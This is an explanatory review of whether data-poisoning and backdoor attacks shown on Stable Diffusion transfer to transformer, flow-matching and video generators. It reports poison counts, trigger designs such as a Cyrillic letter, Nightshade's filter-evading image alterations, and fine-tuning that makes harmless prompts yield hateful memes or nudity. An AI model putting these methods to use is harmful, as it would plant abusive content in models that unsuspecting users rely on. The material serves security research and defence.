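# Whether data poisoning results from Stable Diffusion hold for transformer, flow-matching and video generators

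## How newer image and video generators differ from Stable Diffusion

Text-to-image generators are machine-learning models that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, became the one that security researchers studied most, mainly because its developers published the trained weights (the numbers that determine what a model does) for anyone to download. The developers had trained it on pictures and captions from the open web. This raised the concern that someone could control what other people's copies draw by planting bad examples where a developer would collect them, or by tampering with the weights and passing them on. Researchers showed that a small number of doctored image-caption pairs, or one doctored component, could make Stable Diffusion answer harmless prompts with hateful or explicit pictures.

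The models in those experiments had a U-Net at their core, a convolutional network that removes noise from an image. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both from 2024, replaced the U-Net and changed most of the components around it. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tuning Just Enough* that most attacks on text encoders, the networks that turn a prompt into vectors, had targeted Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that models with several encoders remained largely unexplored. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the older findings hold for newer generators.

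### One prompt through Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses three separately trained networks to turn a prompt such as "a lighthouse on a cliff at dusk" into an image.

The text encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs so that a caption and a matching picture get similar vectors. CLIP splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for each position in a sequence of 77. The Stable Diffusion developers kept CLIP frozen, leaving its weights unchanged while they trained the U-Net.

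Stable Diffusion's U-Net removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, rather than from its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) chose this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because diffusion on full-size images took the most powerful models 150 to 1,000 days of computing on one GPU. They first trained an autoencoder, in which one network compresses a picture and another restores it, and then did all the noise removal on the latent. In versions 1.1 to 1.4, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the autoencoder reduces height and width by a factor of 8 and outputs 4 channels, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

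Generation starts from a latent filled with random noise. At every step the U-Net receives the noisy latent, the current noise level and the CLIP vectors. The text enters through cross-attention, which gives each region of the image a mix of the CLIP vectors, weighted toward those most relevant to it. The U-Net estimates the noise and the sampling program removes part of it. After tens of steps, the autoencoder's second half turns the latent into a picture of a lighthouse. During training, the developers add known noise to a picture's latent and adjust the U-Net until its estimate of that noise is close.

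Stable Diffusion's U-Net learns what to draw for "lighthouse" from training pictures with that word in their captions, so enough mislabeled pictures will change what it draws. Because CLIP is frozen, poisoned training pairs change only the U-Net, and an attacker who wants to change CLIP has to attack it directly.

The training data also matter. CompVis trained the 1.x models on subsets of LAION-2B, a collection of images and English captions from the web. The developers say that the collection contains adult material and that they took no extra measures to remove duplicates.

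### The same prompt through Stable Diffusion 3

Stable Diffusion 3 sends the lighthouse prompt to three text encoders. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) kept the CLIP model from version 1.5 (CLIP-L) and added the larger CLIP-G and T5-XXL, a Google language model trained only on text. All three stay frozen. They give the generator a sequence of 154 vectors, half from the two CLIP models and half from T5, and one pooled vector that summarises the whole prompt and comes only from the CLIP models.

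The T5-XXL text encoder has 4.7 billion parameters, while the image model in *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* has two billion, according to Stability AI's FAQ. That is fewer than the older U-Net model SDXL, which has well over three billion. Stable Diffusion 3 can run with any subset of its three text encoders, and so without T5, because Esser and colleagues randomly switched off each encoder 46.3% of the time during training. When human raters compared images made with and without T5, they preferred the version without it in 50% of comparisons on looks, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on spelling out written text. An attacker who tampers with T5 alone may therefore have little effect on images from simple prompts, but this is a guess based on image quality and needs its own test.

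Newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which uses the same kind of network as language models. It cuts the latent into two-by-two squares and treats each one as a token, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image becomes 4,096 tokens. These sit in one sequence with the text tokens. Attention runs across the whole sequence, while text and image keep separate weights for everything else. The image tokens also affect the text tokens, so both change from layer to layer, whereas the text vectors in the older cross-attention design stay the same throughout. It is hard to predict whether a false link between a word and a picture forms more or less easily in such a network.

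The training objective also changed to rectified flow, which trains the network to predict the direction of a straight path between noise and data instead of the noise alone. The two objectives are closely related, since Esser and colleagues rewrite the rectified flow loss as ordinary noise prediction with a different weighting of the noise levels. They also compared 61 training formulations under equal conditions. Plain rectified flow ranked below the noise-prediction recipe of older latent diffusion models, and it did better only when they sampled the middle of the path more often during training. Stable Diffusion 3 uses this improved variant.

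The autoencoder still downsamples by a factor of 8, but its latent has 16 channels instead of 4, so it loses less detail. This affects any attack that hides a faint signal in an image or puts one in the starting noise, because a pattern made for a 4-channel latent does not fit a 16-channel one.

Training captions also changed. Web captions tend to name only the main subject, so Esser and colleagues had CogVLM, a vision-language model, write new ones and trained on an even mix of original and machine-written captions. They kept half of the web captions because CogVLM might not know some concepts. They compared two otherwise identical models, each trained for 250,000 steps, on GenEval, a benchmark of whether the right objects appear in the right colours, numbers and places. The overall score was 43.27% with the original captions and 49.78% with the mix. Such recaptioning may also separate a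 poisoned picture from the caption that an attacker wrote for it.

Before full-scale training, the team filtered out explicit images and near-duplicates. Stability AI pre-trained the released Medium version on one billion images, a mix of synthetic and filtered public data.

### FLUX.1

FLUX.1 comes from Black Forest Labs, whose staff include several developers of the original Stable Diffusion. It is another rectified flow transformer, and Black Forest Labs gives the size of its dev version as 12 billion parameters, much larger than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The company has published the weights, but Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, had to reconstruct the design from the source code and notes that the company has not disclosed the dataset or training settings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the company filtered or recaptioned its training data.

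FLUX.1 has two text encoders, CLIP and T5, and uses them differently from Stable Diffusion 3. T5 supplies a vector for every token, up to 512 of them. CLIP supplies one pooled vector for the whole prompt, which the model adds to its encoding of the current time step. *SHIFT* (2026) describes how that sum sets scaling and gating values inside the transformer's blocks. CLIP, which carried the entire prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5, therefore provides general guidance in FLUX.1, while the details of the prompt reach the image tokens through T5. An attack on CLIP carried over from Stable Diffusion 1.5 would target a component with a different role.

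*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), a report on an image-editing model, describes a network whose early blocks keep separate weights for text and image, as in Stable Diffusion 3. The 38 later blocks process both kinds of token with shared weights. The paper also reports how accurately each model family's autoencoder reconstructs images, using a standard score in decibels where higher is better. The original Stable Diffusion autoencoder scored 25.0, while those of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which both have 16 channels, scored 29.6 and 31.1.

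These are the image models that recur in the poisoning experiments:

| Model | Backbone | Training objective | Text encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | U-Net | Diffusion (noise prediction) | CLIP-L |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | U-Net | Diffusion | OpenCLIP |
| SDXL | U-Net | Diffusion | CLIP-L, CLIP-G |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Transformer | Rectified flow | CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1 | Transformer | Rectified flow | CLIP (pooled vector only), T5 |

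Chen and colleagues group Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 1.5 as a CLIP-L model, but the 2.x line uses OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP. Greenberg notes this for version 2.1.

### What video adds

A video generator needs a way to pass information between frames to keep a scene consistent. Esser and colleagues adapted their image transformer to do this. They started from the trained image weights, let each patch span two frames, and added an attention operation over all tokens in the clip, across both space and time. They then trained the model on 16-frame clips at 256 by 256 pixels. For poisoning, the starting weights matter as much as the new layers, because a video model built from an image model may inherit poisoning from the image weights unless video training removes it. In video, an attacker can also make the unwanted content a movement, or have it appear in only part of a clip, where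 a check of single frames could miss it. Because the training examples are captioned clips, a count of poisoned examples in a video study is not equivalent to the same count in an image study.

### Terms for the attacks

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering examples in its training data. A crude kind, the dirty-label poison, pairs an image with a caption that does not match it, such as a picture of a cat captioned "a dog in a park". Other poisons keep an accurate caption and change something in the picture.

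*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attack methods, describes a backdoored model as one that performs normally on clean inputs but produces the attacker's content when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a single odd character. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a prompt for a dog on a bench produces a bird when it contains a Cyrillic "o", which looks just like the Latin letter. The trigger may also be a pattern in the random noise from which generation starts, in which case the prompt plays no part.

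Poisoning and backdoors overlap but are not the same. Teaching a model to draw cats for every mention of "dog" is poisoning, but there is no secret trigger, and ordinary users will run into the fault at once. An attacker can also install a backdoor by changing a model's weights, without adding any pictures to a training set. The backdoor targets in BackdoorDM include a fixed image, a patch pasted onto the picture, an extra object, a swapped object and a change of style.

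### Three kinds of attacker

A result about poisoning means little until one knows what the attacker was allowed to do. Published experiments assume very different powers.

The weakest attacker can only put pictures and captions where a developer may collect them. The developer then chooses the filters, may rewrite the captions, and decides how long to train. Pretraining is a model's first training, on a very large set of pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's set had a billion, so a hundred planted pictures would be one in ten million. Fine-tuning is later training of the finished model on a smaller set, and in a set of a thousand the same hundred would be one in ten. An experiment on fine-tuning therefore gives rather little evidence about pretraining.

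A stronger attacker runs the fine-tuning. The attacker downloads a clean model, trains it on data they choose, and uploads the result, either as a complete model or as a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that trains while the original model stays frozen. They set the share of poison and the number of steps, and can add a term to the training loss to keep ordinary outputs from changing. The original developer's filtering and recaptioning do not affect this data. *TrojFlow* (Qi and Xu, 2024), a study of backdoors in small rectified flow models, assumes an even stronger attacker, who controls both the training and the starting noise that the victim's copy uses to make pictures.

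The remaining attacker edits released weights, often in one component. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the text encoders but has no access to the rest of the generator or the original training data. This is plausible because people swap text encoders in and out as ready-made parts. The victim may supply the trigger by pasting a prompt from an untrusted source or using a prompt-rewriting tool that inserts it. Chen and colleagues install their backdoor by training the encoder, so the attack is hard to classify as either weight editing or fine-tuning, but they never train the image generator itself. The attack needs pairs of prompts but no images.

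A different backbone or training objective matters to the data contributor and the fine-tuner, because both rely on training the generator. A weight editor who targets text encoders can mostly ignore those changes, but has to consider how many encoders there are and what each one feeds. Filtering and machine-written captions mainly affect the data contributor.

### What "it carries over" could mean

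To test whether an attack that worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also works on FLUX.1, researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of test outputs that show the behaviour the attacker wanted. Studies judge those outputs in different ways. Lin and colleagues point out that one earlier study trained a separate classifier for each of its three attack targets, while another used a general image classifier whose categories often did not match the target. Lin and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o questions about each image. Two attacks that both score 80% under different judging methods may therefore not be equally successful.

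For a data contributor, the deciding question is how many poisoned examples the attack needs. An attack may still work on a newer generator but be impractical because it now takes a hundred times as many images. Reports of experiments should give both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data, as Lin and colleagues do, since either figure alone can mislead.

Researchers also check whether ordinary outputs stay normal, since a backdoor that spoils every picture will not stay hidden for long. They usually give the tampered model clean prompts and compute FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), or a score for how well picture and prompt agree. Lin and colleagues also check whether the triggered pictures keep the rest of their content. If the attack is supposed to turn a picture of a cat in a suitcase black and white, for example,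 the cat and the suitcase should still be there. An attack can succeed every time and still fail this test badly.

Backdoor experiments with harmless targets do not show how hard it is to make a newer generator produce explicit or disturbing images. Many experiments use targets such as a cat in place of a dog or a change of painting style, which the model can already draw, so the attack only has to redirect it. Stable Diffusion 1.x was trained on data that included adult material. Stable Diffusion 3 was trained after a filter for explicit images, and for FLUX.1 Kontext, Batifol and colleagues report safety training against intimate images made without consent and against child sexual abuse material. Where a model was trained on few images of some kind, a poison may have to teach the content as well as redirect to it, which could take far more examples. Alternatively, a little fine-tuning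 might easily restore the content.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To tell whether a newer generator is more or less vulnerable than an older one, an experimenter has to use the same poisoned data, share of poison, number of training steps and target for both, and judge their output in the same way. Few published comparisons do all of that. The number of steps alone can change the conclusion. Qi and Xu compared their backdoored rectified flow model with an earlier attack on a diffusion model. After 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, the success rates were 75.57% for the flow model and 0% for the diffusion model, but after 100,000 steps they were 92.71% and 90.10%. Qi and Xu took the diffusion figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning that attack, so some of the remaining gap may come from other differences between the two set-ups.

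If an attack is weaker on Stable Diffusion 3 than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even a careful side-by-side test cannot identify the cause, because the backbone, objective, encoders, autoencoder, captions and filtering all changed at once. Isolating the cause would take an experiment like the one Esser and colleagues ran for captions, comparing two models that differ only in the factor under study. Such experiments are expensive at full scale, and outsiders cannot run them for FLUX.1 without its training data.

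Using the same settings on both models can also be unfair. An attacker's learning rate and step count usually come from trial and error on the older model, and a 12-billion-parameter transformer may need different ones. An attack that succeeds with the old settings is decent evidence of a real weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence of safety, because a real attacker would keep adjusting the settings.

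## Stable Diffusion v2 trained to answer harmless prompts with hateful or sexual images

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 until it answered prompts such as "a photo of a cat" with hateful memes. Twenty mislabeled training pairs were enough for all four memes they tried, and five were enough for some. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 were available by the time they presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, but every model in the study has a U-Net and a single CLIP-type text encoder.

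The attacker in this study fine-tunes the model, either to upload it to a site such as Hugging Face or as a hired contractor. A company then builds an image service on the model, and a user who asks for a cat gets the meme. There is no secret trigger, because the attacker wants certain people to see the image by accident and so picks a harmless prompt they are likely to type. Wu and colleagues used cats and dogs instead of the most harmful pairings, such as an antisemitic image in answer to a request for a kippah.

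The memes were Pepe the Frog, Porky, Sheeeit and the antisemitic caricature Happy Merchant. Wu and colleagues chose memes because safety software often misses them. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker rates Pepe the Frog as safe, and a classifier that was over 90% accurate on unsafe images in general was 44.19% accurate on hateful memes.

For each meme, the researchers took close variants from an archive of 4chan posts and gave them all the same caption, "a photo of a cat" or, in a second set of runs, "a photo of a dog". These are dirty-label poisons. Each training set contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 of these pairs and no other data, and the model went through its set 40 times. With the paper's batch settings, training on 20 pairs takes about 200 weight updates, which is very little training.

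### How many pairs it took

Wu and colleagues generated 100 pictures from the poisoned prompt and used BLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into vectors, to compute the pictures' average similarity to the original meme. They do not report an attack success rate. With five pairs, the similarity was 77.31% for Happy Merchant but only 52.85% for Pepe the Frog. The highest similarity for Happy Merchant was 81.34%.

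The same encoder gives the clean model's pictures of cats and trucks, which are unrelated, a similarity of 60.49%, so 52.85% may mean very little resemblance. The sample pictures fit that reading. With five pairs, the Pepe model drew some real cats and some cats in a cartoon style. With 20, the pictures all closely resembled the meme, and with 50 the ears and whiskers had almost disappeared. The finding that 20 pairs suffice therefore rests on both the scores and a look at the samples. The researchers set no threshold for success in advance and recruited no human raters.

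Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*. They planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion with methods for teaching a model a particular dog or face from a few photos. Some of these methods reuse existing words and train only the image generator. The vector for "dog" then stays the same while the generator has to fit both the word's old meaning and the attacker's object, so it sometimes draws one and sometimes the other. Methods that add a new token with its own vector gave a more reliable backdoor. Wu and colleagues reused ordinary words, so their poison had to displace an existing meaning.

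The number of poisoned pairs needed to break Stable Diffusion v2 depends on how much the attacker's picture differs from what the model already draws for the caption. When Wu and colleagues captioned the Pepe images "a photo of a cartoon frog", five pairs brought the similarity to 84.86%, compared with 49.32% for "dog". Choosing a caption closer to the picture lets the attacker use fewer poisoned images but limits which prompts they can target.

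The counts of 5 and 20 also come from training sets with no clean data, so they give almost no guide to poisoning a large mixed set, which Nightshade, a separate poisoning method, addresses. They also don't transfer to fine-tuning a model the size of FLUX.1. In Stable Diffusion v2, cutting training from 40 passes through the 20 pairs to 10 still worked fairly well in some cases.

### Why other prompts changed too

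After training on Happy Merchant images captioned "a photo of a cat", the model also generated the meme for "a photo of a dog" and, to a lesser extent, for airplanes and trucks. Wu and colleagues call this spread to other prompts a side effect. It is a problem for the attacker because a company testing the model before adopting it will probably prompt it for a dog.

Poisoning also worsened the model's FID, which the researchers computed on 2,000 captions from MSCOCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. FID rose from 40.4 for the clean model to 91.9 after training on 20 Happy Merchant pairs. In another example, it rose from 46.8 with five pairs to 160.3 with fifty, so the researchers used 20 pairs for most later tests.

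Wu and colleagues attribute this to conceptual similarity, meaning how alike the clean model's pictures for two prompts are. They measured it by generating 100 pictures for each prompt and averaging the BLIP similarity over all pairs. In the slides for their talk, cats have a similarity of 86.67 to other cats, 74.57 to dogs, 66.72 to airplanes and 62.23 to trucks. The more similar a prompt was to the poisoned one, the more its pictures looked like the meme after poisoning. This held for every meme, whether the poisoned word was "cat" or "dog". An attacker or defender can therefore use the clean model to estimate which prompts the poisoning will affect.

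Four concepts are a small sample, though, and the test prompts also all begin with "a photo of a", like the poisoned caption. If the model partly learned to draw the meme for that phrase, images of trucks would change too, however little trucks resemble cats.

Prompts that share only some words with a backdoor's trigger phrase can also activate it. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 to add a small patch to the picture whenever the prompt contained the phrase "I love diffusion". The patch also appeared for prompts with only some of those words, until they added training examples that paired parts of the phrase with normal pictures.

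One of Wu and colleagues' tests suggests that the shared phrase is not the main cause. They added ten correctly captioned pictures, all with the caption "a photo of a cartoon automobile", to the 20 poisoned ones. If the phrase caused most of the effect, these pictures should have weakened it for every prompt. However, dog prompts still produced pictures with 80.16% similarity to the meme, almost as high as the 81.19% for cats. The concept therefore seems to matter more than the wording for dogs, though the phrase may still explain part of the effect for trucks and airplanes, which were only mildly affected to begin with.

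The text encoder could affect which prompts count as similar. OpenCLIP, the only encoder in Stable Diffusion v2, was trained on image-caption pairs, which puts words close together when their pictures look alike. T5, which supplies most of the text information in FLUX.1, was trained on text alone. Cats and dogs are probably close in T5 as well, so the poisoning seems likely to spread to similar prompts, but it could affect more or fewer of them than in Stable Diffusion v2. The similarity measurement would work on any generator because it uses only the clean model's images.

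### One correctly captioned picture

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the attacker could limit the side effect by adding one ordinary, correctly captioned dog picture to the 20 poisoned pairs. Dog prompts then produced dogs again, and airplane and truck prompts also returned to normal, although the training set contained no airplanes or trucks. The cat prompt still produced the meme. Adding a picture unrelated to the poisoned word does not help, as the cartoon cars showed.

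These are the FID scores for Happy Merchant, the meme that did the most damage:

| Fine-tuning set | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 40.4 |
| 20 poisoned pairs captioned as a cat | 91.9 |
| The same, plus one correct dog picture | 49.4 |
| 5 poisoned pairs with a caption close to the meme | 44.2 |
| The same, plus one correct cartoon dog picture | 41.9 |

With the other three memes, the model trained on 20 poisoned pairs and one dog picture had an FID between 40.4 and 42.6, barely different from the clean model's. A company that checked only FID would have little reason to reject it.

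The correction weakened the attack a little. With Happy Merchant, similarity to the meme fell by 10.92 points for the dog prompt and by 5.39 points for the cat prompt. The dog prompt had gone from producing meme-like pictures to ordinary dogs with a drop only twice as large as the one for cats, so a five-point drop may also be visible in the images.

One picture undoes so much of the damage that the side effect seems to come largely from the tiny training set, and the U-Net may have little to do with it. When a model is fine-tuned only on 20 memes with the same caption, no example preserves the meaning of "dog". A fine-tuning set of several thousand varied pictures would include dogs, so the side effect might spread much less on any architecture.

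Zhai and colleagues reached a similar result by changing the training loss to penalise the model when its noise estimates on ordinary prompts moved away from those of a frozen clean copy. Their backdoored models scored between 12.75 and 13.44 on FID, against 12.97 for clean Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used 10,000 captions and a different model from Wu and colleagues, so only the changes from each clean model's score can be compared. Their task was also easier, because the trigger in the main experiments was an invisible character, and the word "dog" could keep its meaning whenever that character was absent.

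A model's FID can improve while its output on related prompts gets worse. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 100,000 steps on a large set of web images in which 1% of the pairs linked a nonsense word to one celebrity. FID improved slightly, from 39.78 to 37.79, but when prompts named other celebrities, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised them fell from 91.60% to 77.04%. The comparison model had not gone through the 100,000 steps, so some of the drop may come from the long fine-tuning rather than the poison. Even so, testers looking for this kind of poisoning should prompt for concepts closely related to likely targets as well as for random everyday scenes.

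### Rewording, further training and other versions

Users rarely type the exact caption the attacker trained on, but small changes in wording made little difference to the results. Wu and colleagues trained with "a photo of a cat" and one correcting dog picture. The similarity to Happy Merchant was 80.93% for that prompt, 80.50% for "an image of a cat" and 82.05% for "a picture of a cat". With the Pepe model that used "cartoon frog", the original prompt scored 82.47%, and prompts with "popular", "political" or "naked" added before those words scored between 81.31% and 83.64%.

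All of these prompts name one thing in a few words. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave prompts with several concepts to later work. This limitation matters more for newer generators, which people often use with long descriptions of a scene. Stable Diffusion 3 also learned partly from machine-written captions, which are longer and more literal. A link learned from a five-word caption may or may not weaken when "cat" is one word among eighty. The short template could therefore have made the attack look more reliable than it would be in normal use, even on Stable Diffusion v2.

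The poison also survived a small amount of further training. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model on ten pictures of a cartoon car, as a company might do to add a character. The model learned the car, but its cat pictures stayed more than 75% similar to the meme. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated pictures is a weak test of a defence. Zhai and colleagues gave one of their backdoored models 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, and the patch still appeared. They could remove the backdoor quickly by training on normal pictures paired with prompts that had the trigger in the right position, but this requires the defender to know the trigger.

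The same attack worked on three versions of Stable Diffusion. With Happy Merchant as the target, similarity was 82.37% for version 1.5, 80.93% for 2.0 and 79.70% for 2.1. The 2.x models have a different text encoder from version 1.5, so the attack does not depend on one particular encoder. All three versions have a U-Net and a single text encoder, so the comparison does not show whether the attack depends on either feature. Wu and colleagues did not test SDXL, which has a U-Net and two text encoders and would have been a useful intermediate case.

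They expect the attack to also work on closed models such as OpenAI's DALL·E, since these also turn a prompt into vectors that guide the image. The same argument would apply to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. It makes it reasonable to guess that a false link can form in these models, but it doesn't show how many training pairs that would take or how far the damage would spread. Outsiders also cannot fine-tune a closed model in the way the experiment requires.

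### Sexual images

Wu and colleagues ran one test with sexual content. They used 20 poisoned pairs and one correct dog picture, as before, but replaced the memes with images of nude women. The prompt "a photo of a cat" then produced nudity, while "a photo of a dog" still produced dogs. The researchers show randomly selected example pictures but give no similarity score, detector count or success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack worked or whether nudity took more or fewer pairs than a meme.

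Even so, the test bears on whether filtering training data protects a model. Stable Diffusion v2 was trained on web images after an automatic detector had removed explicit ones. If 20 pictures were enough to bring nudity back, filtering before pretraining does little against an attacker who fine-tunes the model later. But enough explicit images may have slipped past the detector for the model to have already learned to generate nudity, in which case the poison only had to link it to harmless prompts. The same uncertainty applies to Stable Diffusion 3, whose training data was also filtered.

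Braun and colleagues report counts of explicit content after data poisoning, although for a different kind of attack. They tested whether a backdoor survives concept erasure, which alters a finished model's weights so that it can no longer draw a particular concept, such as nudity. They poisoned 1% of a large fine-tuning set for Stable Diffusion v1.4 to link a nonsense word to explicit images. They then applied six erasure methods, generated pictures for 931 prompts with the nonsense word added in front, and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet, a nudity detector.

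After the same erasure, the count averaged 156 for poisoned models and 72 for clean models across the six methods. Poisoning made some methods much less effective. With RECE, the count rose from 52 to 333, and with three others it rose by between 20% and 359%. With the remaining two it fell, from 197 to 126 and from 18 to 2. The researchers were surprised that poisoning could make erasure look better.

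The 931 prompts came from a collection of requests already labelled as sexual, so the experiment measures how well a hidden word can restore content that someone tried to remove, not how often a harmless request would produce it. Stable Diffusion v1.4 had also learned from data that included adult material, so the poison did not have to teach it anything new. The poisoned share was 1%, a hundred times smaller than in Wu and colleagues' set-up, and the training was far longer. The experiment is therefore the better guide to what happens when clean data surrounds the poison, although 1% is still a very large share for someone who can only plant images on the web.

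Other work on U-Net models mentions explicit content mostly as a possible danger. Zhai and colleagues warn that a trigger could make a model produce pornography from an innocent prompt, but they tested patches, swapped objects and painting styles. Huang and colleagues say users might unknowingly receive explicit images from a downloaded model. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), a study of backdoors in CLIP, gives a similar warning, but its nudity experiment mapped words associated with nudity to an empty prompt so that the model would stop drawing it.

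*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) compares how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 and two generators with several text encoders, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, produce nudity under the same attack. The attack hides a few lines of code in the text encoders that shift the prompt's vectors when a trigger character is present, and it uses no poisoned data. With ordinary MSCOCO captions, the share of pictures that a vision-language model judged to contain nudity rose from 0.3% to 19.3% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.6% to 46.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and from 0.8% to 90.5% for FLUX.1.

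The model with only one encoder was thus the least affected, which is weak evidence against the idea that the older models were easy to attack because they had a single CLIP encoder. The evidence is weak because Briglia and colleagues changed both the CLIP and T5 encoders in the newer models and chose where to intervene separately for each encoder. The result does indicate that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 can draw nudity when steered toward it, so a data poisoner might only need to redirect them. It doesn't show whether a few dozen mislabeled pairs could do that. Braun and colleagues tested nudity on FLUX.1, but they altered the weights directly and used no poisoned training images.

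## Nightshade and the number of poisoned images needed

Wu and colleagues' 20 mislabelled pairs had no clean data around them, whereas an attacker who can only post pictures online has to hope that a developer collects them along with millions of others. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied that attacker in *Nightshade*. They built the Nightshade program at the University of Chicago for artists who don't want companies to train on their pictures. Artists run their pictures through it before posting them. If a developer trains on enough of these pictures, the model draws the wrong thing for an everyday word, such as a cat for "dog", without any trigger. People downloaded the app 250,000 times in the first five days after its release.

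All four models that Shan and colleagues poisoned have U-Nets. Their study is still the main evidence that about a hundred poisoned images can corrupt a large image generator, but that number depends a lot on how they trained the models.

### How few pictures show any one thing

Earlier attacks on image classifiers had to control more than 5% of the training set for a backdoor and 20% for general damage. For a generator trained on 600 million pictures, even 1% would mean planting six million. Shan and colleagues argued that an attacker who wants to change "dog" has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs and closely related animals, which are a tiny part of the training set. They called this scarcity concept sparsity.

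They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used collection of 600 million captioned pictures. For every noun they counted the captions that contain it. They also made a wider count that included related words, meaning words whose vectors lie close together in CLIP's text encoder. More than 92% of the nouns appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, which is 240,000 pictures. Here are four of the words that people often use in prompts, with the percentages converted to numbers of pictures:

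| Word | Captions with the word | Captions with it or a related word |
|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% (about 1 million) | 3.28% (about 20 million) |
| dragon | 0.049% (294,000) | 0.104% (624,000) |
| fantasy | 0.040% (240,000) | 0.047% (282,000) |
| alien | 0.0087% (52,000) | 0.012% (72,000) |

Shan and colleagues write that a concept generally has training pictures "on the order of thousands", but the percentages they report for these concepts imply at least tens of thousands, and sometimes millions. The lower figure fits only the smallest model in the study, which they trained on a million pictures. In a web-scale dataset, concept sparsity reduces the number of pictures an attacker needs only from millions to thousands, so something else must explain a figure of one hundred.

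Coverage is also thin in smaller collections. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of poisoned captions in CLIP's training data, searched a collection of a million captions for ones that suited the object categories of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset. More than half of the categories had fewer than 30 suitable captions.

### Plain mislabelled pairs

Shan and colleagues first tested ordinary dirty-label poison on 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles) under two kinds of training.

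Nightshade trained a small latent diffusion model from scratch on one million captioned images, of which 2,260 on average related to the attacked concept. Adding 500 mislabelled pairs gave an attack success rate of 82% when people judged the output and 77% when a CLIP classifier did. With 1,000 pairs, the rates were 98% and 92%.

Nightshade also reports results from continuing to train three pretrained models, Stable Diffusion v2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, each on 100,000 random LAION images (50,000 according to the appendix) plus the poison. About 750 mislabelled pairs produced a success rate of 85%, and 1,000 pairs raised it above 90%. The CLIP classifier counted a success whenever it found something other than the requested concept, so the rate does not show how often a prompt for a dog produced a cat. With clean models, the classifier found the wrong concept less than 8% of the time.

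The pretrained models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images, over 400 times as many as the small model, yet it took roughly as many poisoned images to corrupt them. This is probably largely because the old images were no longer part of the training. If related images were as common in the update set as in LAION-Aesthetic, each concept had only about 160 correct examples there, and 1,000 mislabelled pairs outnumbered them six to one. The experiment shows how easily a company could damage a good model by updating it on fresh web data, but it doesn't show that 1,000 pairs would have mattered during the original pretraining.

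Style concepts were easier to corrupt than objects, and rarer concepts easier than common ones, as concept sparsity predicts. In 2026, Kakebayashi and Mori repeated the plain attack on Stable Diffusion v2 and SDXL in *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*, again with 100,000 clean pictures. In version 2, a hundred mislabelled pairs had a success rate of only 0.8% on English prompts. The same English-captioned poison had a success rate of 29.8% on Indonesian prompts and 24.9% on Japanese ones.

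Kakebayashi and Mori attribute the difference to the text encoder, which learned mostly from English and places Indonesian and Japanese prompts away from their English equivalents. Training that encoder on a million captioned pictures in each language lowered the rates to 0.8% and 1.2%. Training only the U-Net on the same Indonesian data left the rate at 15.6%. The amount of pretraining data in a language did not significantly predict how well the model resisted the attack in that language, although ten languages is a small sample. The number of poisoned pairs an attack needs therefore depends partly on the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 keeps SDXL's two CLIP encoders and adds T5, which is also the new encoder in FLUX.1.

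### Pictures that look correctly labelled

Developers can catch many mislabelled pairs with a filter that scores how well a caption fits its picture. In Shan and colleagues' test, such a filter found 89% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean data. Nightshade hides the mismatch by starting with a real, accurately captioned picture, such as one of a dog, and altering it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The alteration moves the numbers that the generator's image encoder computes for the picture towards those of, say, a cat, so the generator trains on something closer to a cat. The same filter found only 47% of these pictures.

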